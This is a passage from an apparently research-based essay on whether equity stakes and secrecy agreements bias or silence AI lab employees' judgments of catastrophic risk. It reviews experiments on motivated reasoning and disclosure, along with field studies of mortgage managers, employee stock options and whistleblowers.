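| Brunnermeier and Parker | Strong bias, since she has no sale to get wrong | Strong if she can't sell, weaker if she must decide whether to | No bias from money |
| Mayraz | Bias grows with its value | Bias grows with its value | Bias goes at once |
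| Bénabou | Strong bias, because leaving is costly | Strong if she can't sell | Weaker, but colleagues still influence her |

### Options and long-held shares

Some forms of equity may also reward risk-taking by someone who sees the danger clearly. An option holder gains as the share price rises above her exercise price, but once it is below that price, she loses nothing more if it falls further.

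Suppose a company's shares trade at $83, and rushing out a model has an even chance of raising them to $140 or making them worthless. The average outcome is $70, so a shareholder should oppose rushing. A new employee with an option to buy at $83 should want to rush, because her option pays nothing if the price stays where it is but an average of $28.50 if the company takes the gamble.

Early staff, by contrast, should refuse the gamble, as shareholders should. With an exercise price of $2.89, the average on Anthropic's outstanding options, the holder already has a gain of about $80 and would get $68.56 on average from the gamble. Holders of stock units should also refuse, because the units have no exercise price. The incentive to gamble is therefore mainly a problem for recent options, and a boom in the share price removes it there too.

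Staff who must hold their shares for years may even gain from caution. If Petra can't sell her $10 million stake for four years, an accident in year three costs her as much as one tomorrow. A delay that cut the share price by 5% would cost her $500,000. If it also lowered the chance of a company-ending accident from 10% to 2%, it would save her an expected $800,000, so on financial grounds she should support it.

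That argument assumes she believes the 10%. If holding the shares has halved her estimates, to 5% without the delay and 1% with it, the delay seems to save her only $400,000 and she opposes it. The same shares that give her a reason to be careful can, according to the belief models, lead her to underestimate the risk. Bénabou notes that Bear Stearns employees, who should have known how to hedge, held 30% of the bank's stock until it collapsed. Their stake gave them a strong reason to be careful, but it didn't prevent the collapse.

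Even shareholders who judge the risk accurately care only about harm that lowers the share price. Petra can't lose more than her $10 million stake, whether an accident does $1 billion or $1 trillion of damage to strangers.

### Telling shift from silence

A jump in the share price offers a cleaner test of whether equity changes beliefs or only speech than a comparison of staff with outsiders. If equity only silences people, a doubling of the price should make them more guarded in public but not change their anonymous risk estimates. If it shifts beliefs as Mayraz describes, the anonymous estimates should fall too. Researchers would need to ask the same people before and after, and to pick a jump whose cause is unrelated to risk, such as a favourable tax ruling, because a price rise caused by a successful safety method should lower everyone's estimate.

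An employee who speaks up about risk after selling her equity may have kept quiet about her belief until then, or the equity may have biased the belief itself until she sold. Only an anonymous estimate from before the sale can distinguish the two.

How people run their own lives may reveal more about their beliefs than what they say. Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, argue that people show denial by leaving their life plans unchanged and failing to diversify. Bénabou reports a study of the last housing bubble in which managers who packaged mortgages for sale were more likely than lawyers and unrelated financial analysts to buy a house at the peak. They were spending their own money, so they presumably believed in the market.

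Selling shares is a poor test of whether someone believes in extinction risk. Petra's shares are worth something to her only if she survives, so she could believe in a 15% risk and still sensibly keep them all. Pension savings are a better test, because someone who privately expects a catastrophe within fifteen years has less reason to lock money away for thirty. But a person who expects AI to make everyone rich might also stop saving.

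According to Bénabou and Tirole, people whose beliefs have shifted should also avoid unwelcome information, whereas someone who is privately worried but silent has good reason to read an alarming test report and not mention it. They warn that clever people are not immune, citing studies in which the most numerate were more prone to self-serving reasoning on politically charged questions. A company could look for this avoidance by comparing who opens its internal safety reports with who holds the most unvested equity, although senior staff hold more of it and may have to read the reports anyway.

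Equity may change someone's beliefs about AI without changing their overall risk estimate. It gives Petra a reason to believe both that AI will be extremely powerful, which raises the risk, and that her company will control it, which lowers the risk. Suppose an outsider sees a 50% chance of such AI by 2040 and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, for an overall risk of 10%. Petra might say 80% and 12.5%, which also multiply to 10%, even though she is much more confident about safety. Surveys should therefore ask the two questions separately, because equity is more likely to have lowered the second answer than the first.

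## Experiments on judgment when people are paid to favour one answer

AI companies are unlikely to hand out equity by lottery, so researchers can't compare otherwise identical staff with and without a stake. They can run a similar comparison on a small scale in a laboratory. They give people a reason to prefer one answer, choosing at random who prefers which, then ask for a private estimate and pay for accuracy. Random assignment rules out selection, where people's existing beliefs affect which side they take. The private, paid estimate distinguishes people whose judgment has shifted from those who are keeping their real view quiet, because someone who was only saying what suited her side now earns more by answering truthfully. If her private answer still favours her side, she probably believes it.

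### Predicting a judge's award

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of participants the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One participant played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each guessed what a real judge had awarded after reading the same file, which was $30,560, and then the two tried to settle. According to Autor's lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), participants earned a $1 bonus for a guess within $5,000 of the award, and every $10,000 in the settlement was worth $1 to them.

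Half the pairs learned their roles before they read the file. In these pairs, plaintiffs guessed about $18,600 higher than defendants, and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. The other pairs learned their roles only after reading and guessing. Their plaintiffs guessed about $6,900 higher than their defendants, and 6% of the pairs failed to settle. The $6,900 gap can only be due to chance, since nobody had a role when they guessed, so chance could also explain part of the $18,600 gap.

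A financial stake seems to affect people's judgment mostly while they are taking in the evidence. If that holds for AI staff, an engineer who estimated the risk before a company hired her should be less affected than a graduate who learns the subject while her shares vest.

Seeing the evidence before learning which answer pays can protect people's judgment, but they don't always want that protection. In *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, 2023), advisers chose whether to see the evidence about a product before or after learning which recommendation paid them. Across experiments with more than 9,000 participants, about 30% preferred to see the evidence first, and over 40% preferred to learn about the payment first, which made it easier to fool themselves.

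The lawsuit result has held up only in part. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles before reading the case again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller than in the original study. The researchers then combined the old and new data in a Bayesian analysis, a method for calculating how far evidence should change one's confidence in a claim, and most of the weight went to the hypothesis of no effect. They still called the replication successful, partly because biased weighing of the legal arguments fully accounted for the drop in settlements they observed. That verdict is generous, and it might be fairer to say that the direction of the effect is plausible but the original study overstated its size.

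A $1 bonus is also a weak incentive to judge carefully. In *Role Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glockner (2014) raised the reward for unbiased judgment. They found that people who had played prosecutor or defence counsel still favoured their own side, mainly by playing down the evidence against it.

#### Removing the bias

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tried a remedy on 98 MBA students, who bargained in pairs over the same lawsuit for points towards their grade. Half the pairs wrote down the weaknesses in their own case before guessing the award.

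| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Plaintiff's guess minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |

The remaining gap of $4,676 is too small to distinguish from zero in a group that size. The researchers had earlier tried only warning people about the bias, which made no difference. The warned participants expected the other side to be biased but thought they were immune.

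Before giving her view on a release, Petra could write down the best reasons to think the model is more dangerous than she believes. This would take little time, but it might not work at an AI company. Spamann (2024) found that law students assigned to one side of a moot-court case were still biased after more than 30 hours of work on it, despite an intervention meant to help. Listing opposing reasons may change a view formed in half an hour with a file, but not one formed over a week of building the case.

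Experienced professionals with real money at stake may also be biased. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Each side tended to see the districts that helped its argument as the natural ones to compare with. The study was a survey, so some answers may have been bargaining tactics rather than beliefs.

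### Valuing a company for a client

The experiments in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) come closer to Petra's position, since their participants judged a business on behalf of someone with an interest in the answer. In the first, 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms each read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer, and decided whether the company's accounts complied. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved 29% of the accounts, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. Years of experience made no difference. The auditors had good reason to guard against bias, since they had recently left Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after a criminal conviction, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

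No money depended on the auditors' answers, so the second experiment added a payment. It used 112 people recruited around two Pittsburgh universities, in groups of four: a buyer, a seller, and an agent for each. They all read the same packet about a company called E-Settle. The agents advised their clients, the clients negotiated a price, and each agent then gave the experimenter a private valuation, with instructions to be as impartial as possible. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million. Agents whose private valuations were within $3 million of that figure earned an extra $3.

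On average, sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million and buyers' agents valued it at $9.8 million. The $7.8 million gap is more than half the experts' figure, even though both groups had the same documents and the same reason to be accurate.

The agents were paid in one of three ways. Some got a flat $9. Some got $3 plus 50 cents for every $1 million by which the sale price favoured their client. Others got $3 and could hope for up to $10 of future business if the client was pleased. The pay scheme affected what agents told their clients. About half of those on the first two schemes endorsed the client's valuation without changes, compared with only 17% of those hoping for future business. Most of the changes this last group suggested moved the valuation further in the client's favour. But the scheme had no significant effect on agents' private valuations, and even those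 on a flat fee, who gained nothing from a high or low price, were biased.

If the same held for Petra, money would mostly change what she says, and working for the company would be enough to change what she believes. Selling her shares would then do little for her judgment as long as she kept the job. But the experiment is too small to support that conclusion. Its 56 agents were split across two sides and three pay schemes, so each combination had about nine people. Their answers varied so widely that the test could reliably detect a pay scheme's effect only if the scheme more than doubled the gap between the two sides.

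Moore and colleagues looked for the source of the bias in a third experiment with another 112 people, in which every agent got the flat $9. Some agents never met their clients, some only exchanged papers with them, and some spent a few minutes getting to know them. Sellers' agents again gave higher valuations than buyers' agents, $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Friendliness made no measurable difference. Agents who never met their clients were somewhat less biased than the rest, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

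Participants also underestimated their own bias. In the second experiment, buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their private valuation by about $130,000, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. In the third, 57% of agents bet money that their figure was within $1.5 million of the experts', and 25% were right. So if an AI researcher sincerely says that her shares affect her judgment only slightly, that is weak evidence that she is right.

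### Owning the thing one judges

An employee with equity has a stake of her own, unlike an agent who works for someone with a stake. In *Ownership, Learning, and Beliefs* (2021), Hartzmark, Hirshman and Imas gave some participants a good to own and showed owners and non-owners the same information about its quality. Owners overreacted to the information and were more optimistic than non-owners after good news and more pessimistic after bad news. Non-owners changed their minds about as much as the evidence warranted. The models of Mayraz and of Brunnermeier and Parker would instead lead us to expect owners to be too optimistic throughout.

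The researchers traced this to attention. People think more about things they own, so they give too much weight to the latest news about those things. The researchers also compared the price owners wanted for the good with the price others would pay. The gap, known as the endowment effect, doubled after good news and disappeared after bad news.

This makes the effect of equity harder to predict than if owning shares simply made staff optimistic. On this account, Anthropic's staff would have drawn too much confidence from the steep rise in its share price before the listing. But they might also react more strongly than an outsider to a failed safety test, because they follow news about their company more closely. They would be overreacting to news about value, though, and a model can be both more dangerous and more profitable. No participant in this study had to judge whether a good could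 hurt strangers.

### Arguing one side

Some lab staff explain and defend the company's safety work in public. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied experienced debaters at international competitions, where organisers randomly assign them to argue for or against a motion. After preparing their case, debaters became more confident in their assigned side's position and gave answers to related factual questions that were more favourable to it.

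The effect was smaller than in earlier laboratory studies, but it remained after debaters heard an hour of opposing arguments and when the reward for accurate answers was ten times larger. This is striking because debaters practise seeing both sides and know that their side was assigned by chance. An employee who defends her company's safety record has no similar reminder that her role may have shaped her view. She would probably say that she defends it because she believes in it, and after a year it would be hard for her or anyone else to check whether the belief came first.

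The debaters' need to convince an audience may explain the effect better than comfort does. In an earlier pair of experiments, Schwardmann and van der Weele told some of the 688 participants that they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well on a test. Those participants privately became more overconfident before they had tried to persuade anyone.

### Wishful thinking

Fear is the source of bias in Akerlof and Dickens's model of hazardous jobs, and Engelmann and colleagues (2024) tested this mechanism directly in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*. In five experiments, 1,714 participants tried to identify visual patterns, some of which could bring an electric shock or a loss of money. They were worse at recognising the patterns that could bring a shock or loss, and this bias grew as the patterns became harder to read.

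Paying more for correct answers reduced the bias toward the favoured answer only where extra effort could make the pattern clearer. A lab employee can run another test to see whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon, so rewarding careful work may improve their answer. Extra effort helps much less in estimating the probability of human extinction, so the reward may have no effect there.

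The bias disappeared when participants stood to gain money rather than lose it. Equity looks like a gain when the company grants it. Three years later, when Petra is counting on it to buy a house, a fall in its value may feel like a loss, so it isn't clear whether the finding for gains or the finding for losses applies to her.

Barron (2021), in *Belief updating*, found no wishful thinking about money. Participants estimated the chance of an outcome that would pay them more as they received a series of good and bad signals. Earlier work had suggested that people give more weight to good news than to bad when it concerns their own intelligence or looks. Barron's participants gave both equal weight, and on average their estimates were close to those implied by Bayes' rule. Individuals varied widely, but he found no sizeable group that favoured good news.

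Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, got the opposite result. All his participants looked at price charts and earned a bonus for predicting the price accurately, but some also earned more if the price rose and others if it fell. Those who gained from a rise predicted higher prices than those who gained from a fall. Barron's signals came with known odds, so participants could calculate a correct answer, whereas Mayraz's charts could support several forecasts. Evidence about AI risk is far more like the charts because it is also open to interpretation.

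The form of the question also affects how much people's wishes bias their answers. Most experimental support for wishful thinking comes from studies that ask people to predict an outcome, such as which card will come up. Windschitl and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, found that people guessed in the direction they wanted but stayed realistic when asked how likely the outcome was. By this result, a lab employee's estimate of how likely a catastrophe is should be more trustworthy than her yes or no on whether a model is safe to release, which is the answer that has consequences.

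### Disclosing the conflict

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to declare it. A lab employee could give her risk estimate and add that she owns $10 million of her employer's stock, so that listeners could adjust for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this remedy in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), using jars of coins. Estimators saw a jar only briefly and from a distance, and earned money for guessing its value accurately. Advisers could examine the jar closely and sent the estimator a suggested figure. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed high. In one version, estimators knew when their adviser was paid more for high guesses.

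On average, advisers without a conflict suggested about $16, and estimators guessed about $14. When advisers had an undisclosed conflict, they suggested about $20 and estimators guessed about $17. When the conflict was disclosed, advisers suggested about $24 and estimators guessed about $18. Disclosure led estimators to discount the advice by about $6 instead of $3, but the advice was also $4 higher, so they guessed higher than when the conflict was undisclosed.

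Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers exaggerated to offset the discount they expected from their audience, and that some felt freer to push their own interest once the audience had been warned. Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, adds that audiences adjust too little partly because a number can influence people's estimates even when they know it is irrelevant. In one study he describes, people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number and then estimated the year of Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe. People with higher totals tended to give later years. Similarly, someone who hears an insider put the risk of catastrophe at 2% will tend to start from 2%, even if she knows that the insider owns shares. Cain also found the same problems with disclosure when advisers and estimators worked with house prices instead of coins.

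Sah and Feiler (2020) reported six later experiments in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*. People received good advice and could see that it was good, but they still wanted to change advisers more often when the adviser had disclosed a conflict of interest. So disclosure can lead an audience to trust a biased adviser too much and to turn away an honest one. Audiences may likewise turn away an AI researcher who mentions her equity before giving a well-founded warning, although a warning that goes against her own interest ought to be more believable.

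The most encouraging evidence for disclosure is in Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare*. When advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, the prospect of having to disclose it led many to decline, so that they could say they had none. Disclosure here works by changing who has a stake, so the audience doesn't have to work out how much to discount the advice. For this to work at an AI company, staff need a way to get rid of their stakes, which holders of OpenAI equity have often lacked.

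Outside the laboratory, laws requiring publication of drug companies' payments to doctors have had mixed results. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites research on American states with such laws, where payments fell among doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose among those who had accepted more. Publishing each lab employee's equity might likewise embarrass people with small stakes into selling them but not those with large ones, whose judgment matters more.

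### Groups that share a reward

Equity gives everyone in a company a shared payoff when the company does well. In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) tested a similar shared payoff with dice. One player rolled in private and reported a number, then a second player did the same. If the numbers matched, each player earned that number in euros. Honest pairs would match one time in six on average, but these pairs reported matches almost five times as often, and more often than people who rolled and reported alone. Pairs lied less when the two players' payoffs did not rise together.

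Kocher, Schudy and Spantig (2018), in *I Lie? We Lie! Why?*, also found that people lied more in groups than alone, but disagreed about the cause. In their experiment the increase was just as large when one member's lie earned the others nothing. The increase came from members being able to talk to each other. They gave each other more arguments for lying than for honesty, and came to think that honesty was less expected of them. If that is the main cause, spreading equity more thinly through a company would not make its discussions more honest, but letting people write down their risk estimates before meeting might.

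*Collaborative dishonesty* (Leib and colleagues, 2021) pooled 87,771 decisions by 10,923 people. Groups lied more when the money was larger, and members copied one another, so lying grew as the task went on. They lied less when their lies harmed someone outside the group, which is somewhat reassuring because an AI catastrophe would harm nearly everyone outside the company. However, the harm in these experiments was certain and obvious, while an employee who writes a reassuring sentence in a risk report can tell herself, perhaps correctly, that it will harm nobody.

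All of these players knew what the die had shown. The studies therefore measure misreporting, which, like silence, conceals what a person knows. They provide little evidence on whether a group that repeats a convenient claim comes to believe it. Bénabou's model of collective denial is about belief, so these experiments can't test it.

### From these experiments to AI lab staff

Participants in these experiments had a few dollars at stake, while lab employees can have millions. Larger stakes give people a stronger motive to deceive themselves but also, in ordinary life, a stronger reason to get things right. In the experiment with E-Settle the two incentives were about equal, since a seller's agent on the performance scheme earned $2 for pushing the price up by $4 million and $3 for an accurate private valuation. Petra has a $10 million incentive to favour one answer and almost none to be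 accurate, because nobody pays her more for a better estimate of extinction risk. If the balance between the two incentives matters more than the amounts, these experiments understate her bias. But they also found bias without any partisan pay, and none of them showed that it grows steadily with money, so it would be a mistake to multiply a laboratory effect by the size of a lab employee's stake.

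The tasks were also short, with most taking under an hour and only the moot-court students spending close to a working week on their side. Years on the job could correct a bias, as Petra watches predictions fail, or strengthen it, as she makes more decisions that she would like to have been right. People in the lawsuit studies would have needed to go to court repeatedly to learn that they were too optimistic, and Babcock and colleagues thought that even then they would be more likely to blame the judge than their own judgment. Lab staff get no comparable feedback on their judgments about extinction.

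Random assignment helps these experiments identify causes, but it makes them less representative of staff, who chose their employer. Someone who joined an AI company because she was worried about the risk may resist its influence better than a student randomly assigned to be a defendant. She can also leave, which no participant did for reasons of conscience. But someone who turned down other jobs to work there may be more committed to her side than any student.

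Complexity probably makes this bias worse. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found that people judged more in their own favour when the information was more complex, and Engelmann's participants did so when the patterns were blurrier. Evidence about catastrophic risk is very complex and ambiguous. This is the best reason to expect a real shift in lab staff's judgment, though it comes from studies of wage bargaining and striped patterns, not of AI risk.

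None of the experiments asked participants to estimate the probability of a rare event that had never happened. Researchers could measure how far off a biased guess was by comparing it with the judge's award or the experts' price. They could not run the same test on estimates of extinction risk, because a bonus for accuracy would pay out only if humanity survived. Participants who wanted the money would do best to answer zero, whatever they believed.

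## Studies of employee equity and secrecy agreements in other industries

American house prices doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. The managers who bundled mortgages into securities and traded them were among the people best placed to see the fall coming, and their pay depended on the business continuing. Researchers can check these managers' view of the housing market against what happened, which they can't yet do with estimates of extinction risk.

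Field studies like this one involve real careers and large sums of money, which researchers can't reproduce in a laboratory. But these studies lack random assignment, so researchers need another way to establish causation.

### Mortgage managers and their own homes

After the 2008 financial crash, many people assumed that Wall Street had known it was coming. The official inquiry wrote that "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions", and lawsuits turned up e-mails in which people who helped issue mortgage securities called them garbage. Either managers foresaw the crash and kept quiet about it while they went on selling, or they misjudged the danger.

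Interviews won't settle whether managers who praised mortgages in 2005 believed what they said. A manager may have praised them because his bonus depended on it, and he may say today that he never saw the crash coming because he fears a lawsuit. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) instead examined managers' own homes. Someone who privately expected a crash and merely kept quiet at work would have had no reason to buy a second home at the top of the market, since he would lose his own money and no colleague or customer would reward him for it. Bénabou cites the study as evidence of collective denial.

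The researchers took 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference, held in early 2006. They compared these managers with 400 analysts who covered the shares of large companies other than housebuilders, and with 400 lawyers who didn't practise property law. The analysts are the better comparison because they worked for similar firms and also had good years during the boom. Public records showed which homes these 1,200 people bought and sold from 2000 to 2010.

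| | Mortgage managers | Share analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second homes and upgrades bought in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Homes sold without a replacement in 2006, per 100 homeowners | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Return on trading homes, 2000–2010, compared with never trading | −3.8 points | −2.0 points | −2.0 points |

The managers neither sold early nor held back from buying. After adjusting for age and for who already had several homes, managers bought 6.8 more second homes and upgrades per 100 homeowners than analysts in 2005, a gap that is unlikely to be chance. The gap with the lawyers was about half as large and could be chance. The safest reading is that the managers saw no more than rich people outside the business, and there is decent evidence that they saw less than the analysts.

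The managers also made down payments of the usual size, so they weren't leaving the risk with their lenders. Those who issued mortgage securities did 6 percentage points worse on their own homes than those who bought the securities, so the issuers seem to have believed in them more. People at the firms whose shares fell furthest in the crisis did almost 7 points worse than people at the firms that held up best.

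This design deals with silence better than any statement could, but it deals with selection much less well. Cheng and colleagues say their tests can't distinguish between possible reasons why managers missed the crash. People who like property may go into mortgage finance, and the 2002 purchases hint at this, since managers were already out-buying analysts by 6.5 homes per 100 before the years the researchers count as the bubble. Managers' incomes also rose faster than analysts' did. Managers who expected their bonuses to disappear should have bought cheaper homes relative to their incomes, and they didn't, but the income data are poor. The researchers also couldn't see whether anyone had bet against housing in another account, though they point out that such bets are hard to place.

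The study also compares people by job rather than by shareholding, so it cannot show whether managers with more of the bank's stock were more optimistic than colleagues in the same job with less.

The e-mails and the houses may both reflect what traders believed. A trader could know that one bundle of loans was garbage and still believe that prices would never fall across the whole country at once. Similarly, an engineer at an AI lab could know that one safeguard is weak and sincerely think a catastrophe unlikely. Her non-disclosure agreement would bar her from revealing the weakness, and the public would take her reassuring opinion for the view of someone who had seen everything.

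### Staff who invest in their employer

Workers commonly hold retirement savings in their employer's shares. Enron was an extreme case, with staff holding more than half of their retirement savings in its shares before it went bankrupt in 2001. Benartzi (2001), in *Excessive Extrapolation and the Allocation of 401(k) Accounts to Company Stock*, studied American retirement plans that let workers choose where to put their contributions. Workers put about 10% of this money into their employer's shares at the companies whose shares had done worst over the previous ten years, compared with about 40% at those whose shares had done best.

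How much workers bought of their employer's shares did not predict how the shares performed afterwards, which suggests that the workers had no useful inside knowledge or did not act on it. In a survey that Benartzi used, only about one in six people thought their employer's shares were riskier than the stock market as a whole, although a single company's shares nearly always are.

These workers depended on the company for their wages and chose to tie their savings to it as well. Their choice may reflect loyalty or a wish to look committed, as well as sincere optimism. For this reason, Cheng and colleagues preferred to measure belief by housing rather than company shares. Benartzi also compared different companies, and the successful ones may differ in other ways, such as how hard they encourage staff to buy shares.

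AI lab staff mostly received their equity as pay and often couldn't sell it, so holding it is weaker evidence of what they believe. Benartzi's finding about the effect of past success still applies to them. Anthropic's share price rose almost fifteenfold in the twenty months before its listing, and Benartzi's result suggests that a rise like that would make staff more confident in the company whether or not they had learned anything new about its prospects. The study doesn't show that staff who are more confident in the company's value would also be more confident that its models are safe.

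### Workers called back during the pandemic

In *Motivated Optimism and Workplace Risk*, Orhun, Cohn and Raymond (2024) surveyed American workers whose employers were calling them back to the workplace during the Covid-19 pandemic, some sooner than others, and asked how likely the workers thought they were to catch the virus.

The same infection is much more dangerous for a 60-year-old with a weak heart than for a healthy 25-year-old. If people believe what comforts them, a vulnerable worker who has to go back next week should have the strongest motive to think infection is unlikely. The researchers found that the time left before the return and the risk of dying if infected jointly influenced how likely people thought infection was. Those with a high risk of dying and little time left thought infection was less likely.

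Employers rather than workers set the return dates, which removes some of the selection. If safer workplaces reopened first, everyone who returned early would be more optimistic, whatever their health, so this wouldn't explain why the vulnerable stood out. A better objection is that vulnerable people plan more precautions as the date approaches, in which case part of their optimism was accurate.

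These workers needed to go in, and thinking the office was safe made that easier, even though no one paid them to think so. This is much like Akerlof and Dickens's model of hazardous jobs. A lab could therefore abolish equity and still have staff who underestimate the danger of their work. The cases differ in that staying home protected workers from the office's germs, whereas resigning from an AI company does not reduce an engineer's exposure to a catastrophe.

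### Stock options at companies that misreported their accounts

Employees with equity can lose money by exposing fraud, because the news usually lowers the share price. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that prices fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the revelation of a fraud. Suppose a clerk has an option to buy shares at $50, and they trade at $60 because the company has invented some of its sales. If she reports this and the price falls by 20%, to $48, she would gain nothing by exercising her option. A manager could therefore give her more options to discourage her from reporting the fraud.

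*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) tested whether companies behave as if stock options discourage employees from reporting misconduct. It examined American companies that faced shareholder lawsuits over false accounts between 1996 and 2011. The sample held 784 cases at 663 firms, according to Columbia Business School, where Rajgopal teaches. These firms gave ordinary employees, as opposed to executives, more options while they were misreporting than in years when their accounts were not in question. They also gave them more than firms that faced no such allegation did.

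Among the accused firms, those that avoided whistleblowing allegations had granted options worth 2.44% of their shares, compared with 1.37% at those that faced them, according to a law-firm summary by Posner (2016).

Comparing a firm with itself controls for its permanent features, such as its industry or culture, but not for things that change at the same time as its accounts. A company that is inflating its profits is often short of cash. Options let it pay people without cash, and its inflated share price makes them look generous. Firms may also have avoided whistleblowers because their misreporting was milder or fewer people knew of it. In a published discussion of the study, the accounting scholar Richard Sloan called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and wanted further research to rule out explanations like these.

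The sample also contains only firms whose fraud was detected, so if options sometimes silenced staff well enough to keep fraud hidden, the study understates the effect. Whistleblowers had targeted only about 10% of the firms, as Fortune (2017) noted, so the comparison between firms with and without whistleblowers depends on a few dozen cases.

Even if the options did keep people quiet, the study doesn't show how, because no one asked the employees what they thought of the accounts. A clerk may know that sales are invented and decide to say nothing. Or, because her savings depend on the shares, she may come to believe that the accounts are aggressive but legal.

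Stock options may affect what staff do as well as what they say. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that when companies gave ordinary staff more options, the companies also managed their reported profits more. They did this mostly through business decisions, which can include cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward, and less through accounting entries. The link was weaker at companies under closer monitoring. At an AI lab, a team might cut a test short so that a release falls before the end of the quarter. But this study's finding is also a correlation. The researchers tested whether a shortage of cash or overvalued shares explained it and concluded that neither did, but companies that expand their option plans may differ in ways that nobody measured.

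A large stake could also give staff a reason to stop a fraud early, because it will cost shareholders more the longer it grows. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) found that people with money at risk were no more likely than others to expose fraud. Including staff of companies with generous option plans in that group made no difference. The test was blunt because it grouped these employees with auditors, analysts and shareholders. It doesn't support the idea that equity makes staff more likely to expose fraud, but it can't show that equity made them quieter either.

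### What whistleblowers lose, and what a reward changes

Dyck and colleagues studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read around 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed it, and later recoded every case without looking at their first answers. Excluding cases uncovered by the company's own management or board, employees exposed 17%, more than any other group. The securities regulator exposed 7%, and shareholders 3%.

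Of the employees who spoke out under their own names, 82% said that the company had fired them, pushed them out or changed their duties. Many have said on record that they wouldn't do it again. The lawyer for an employee who exposed misreporting at Xerox said his client would never get another job in corporate America. The paper puts the share of employees who hid their identity at 45% in one place and 37% in another. The lower figure fits the other numbers better, since it leaves 17 named people out of 27, and 14 out of 17 is 82%.

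These harms fell on people who decided that speaking was worth it. Those who expected to suffer more presumably kept quiet, so speaking would have harmed the average employee with something to report more than it harmed those who spoke.

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found similar numbers using a different method. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries, and spent 1.5 to 3 hours on each. Employers or others retaliated in 57–67% of the cases, and speaking out harmed the whistleblower's career in 43–57%. The ranges allow for cases with missing information. Four of the 30 whistleblowers received death threats. At least 87% seemed to act partly for moral reasons, and money was a motive for 27%, although rewards were rarely available.

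The 87% figure doesn't mean that money hardly matters, because the sample contains only people who spoke. Someone who kept quiet to protect her shares isn't on any list of notable whistleblowers. Well-known cases are also more likely to involve people who gave their names. And 43% of the cases involved government bodies, whose staff have no shares in their employer to lose.

Whistleblower rewards show more clearly how money affects the decision to report fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can collect 15–30% of what it recovers. Healthcare employees are more likely to be eligible for these rewards because their companies bill the government often. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, employees exposed 41% of healthcare frauds but only 14% of frauds in other industries. Three whistleblowers whose cases had settled received $35 million, $35 million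 and $70 million, after waiting for years.

The researchers considered three other explanations. A reward might attract false accusations, but frivolous lawsuits were less common in healthcare than elsewhere. People in regulated industries might have stricter consciences, but employees in other regulated industries were no more likely to speak up. Healthcare companies might have fewer layers of management, so that ordinary staff see more, but allowing for this hardly changed the result. Healthcare may still differ in other ways. For example, many employees handle a false bill, whereas a chief financial officer can hide a false valuation from nearly everyone. Even so, the gap is large enough that the reward probably explains a good part of it.

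By contrast, they found no sign that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had encouraged employees to speak. The law was new and there were few cases, so this isn't much evidence against legal protection in general. The finding fits the theory that an employee weighs the value of speaking against everything she stands to lose, since a law against retaliation doesn't replace her salary while she sues.

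Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, studied increases in unemployment benefits, which American states set for themselves and raise at different times. A higher benefit reduces what workers lose if they are fired while leaving most other things unchanged, including how dangerous the workplace is and how observant the workers are. Where benefits rose, workers filed more complaints about their workplaces with the federal safety regulator.

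A state that raises benefits may be changing in other ways too, for instance because its unions are growing stronger. Even so, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of companies that chose their own pay plans. It also isolates the effect on workers' silence, because the hazards already existed and the workers presumably already knew about them.

Unemployment benefits in the United States typically come to a few hundred dollars a week for up to half a year, and changes in them are smaller still. Even a change that small can affect whether someone living from one pay cheque to the next complains. For an AI researcher, the nearest equivalent of a higher benefit is a tender offer that lets her sell some equity for cash.

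### When states narrowed secrecy agreements

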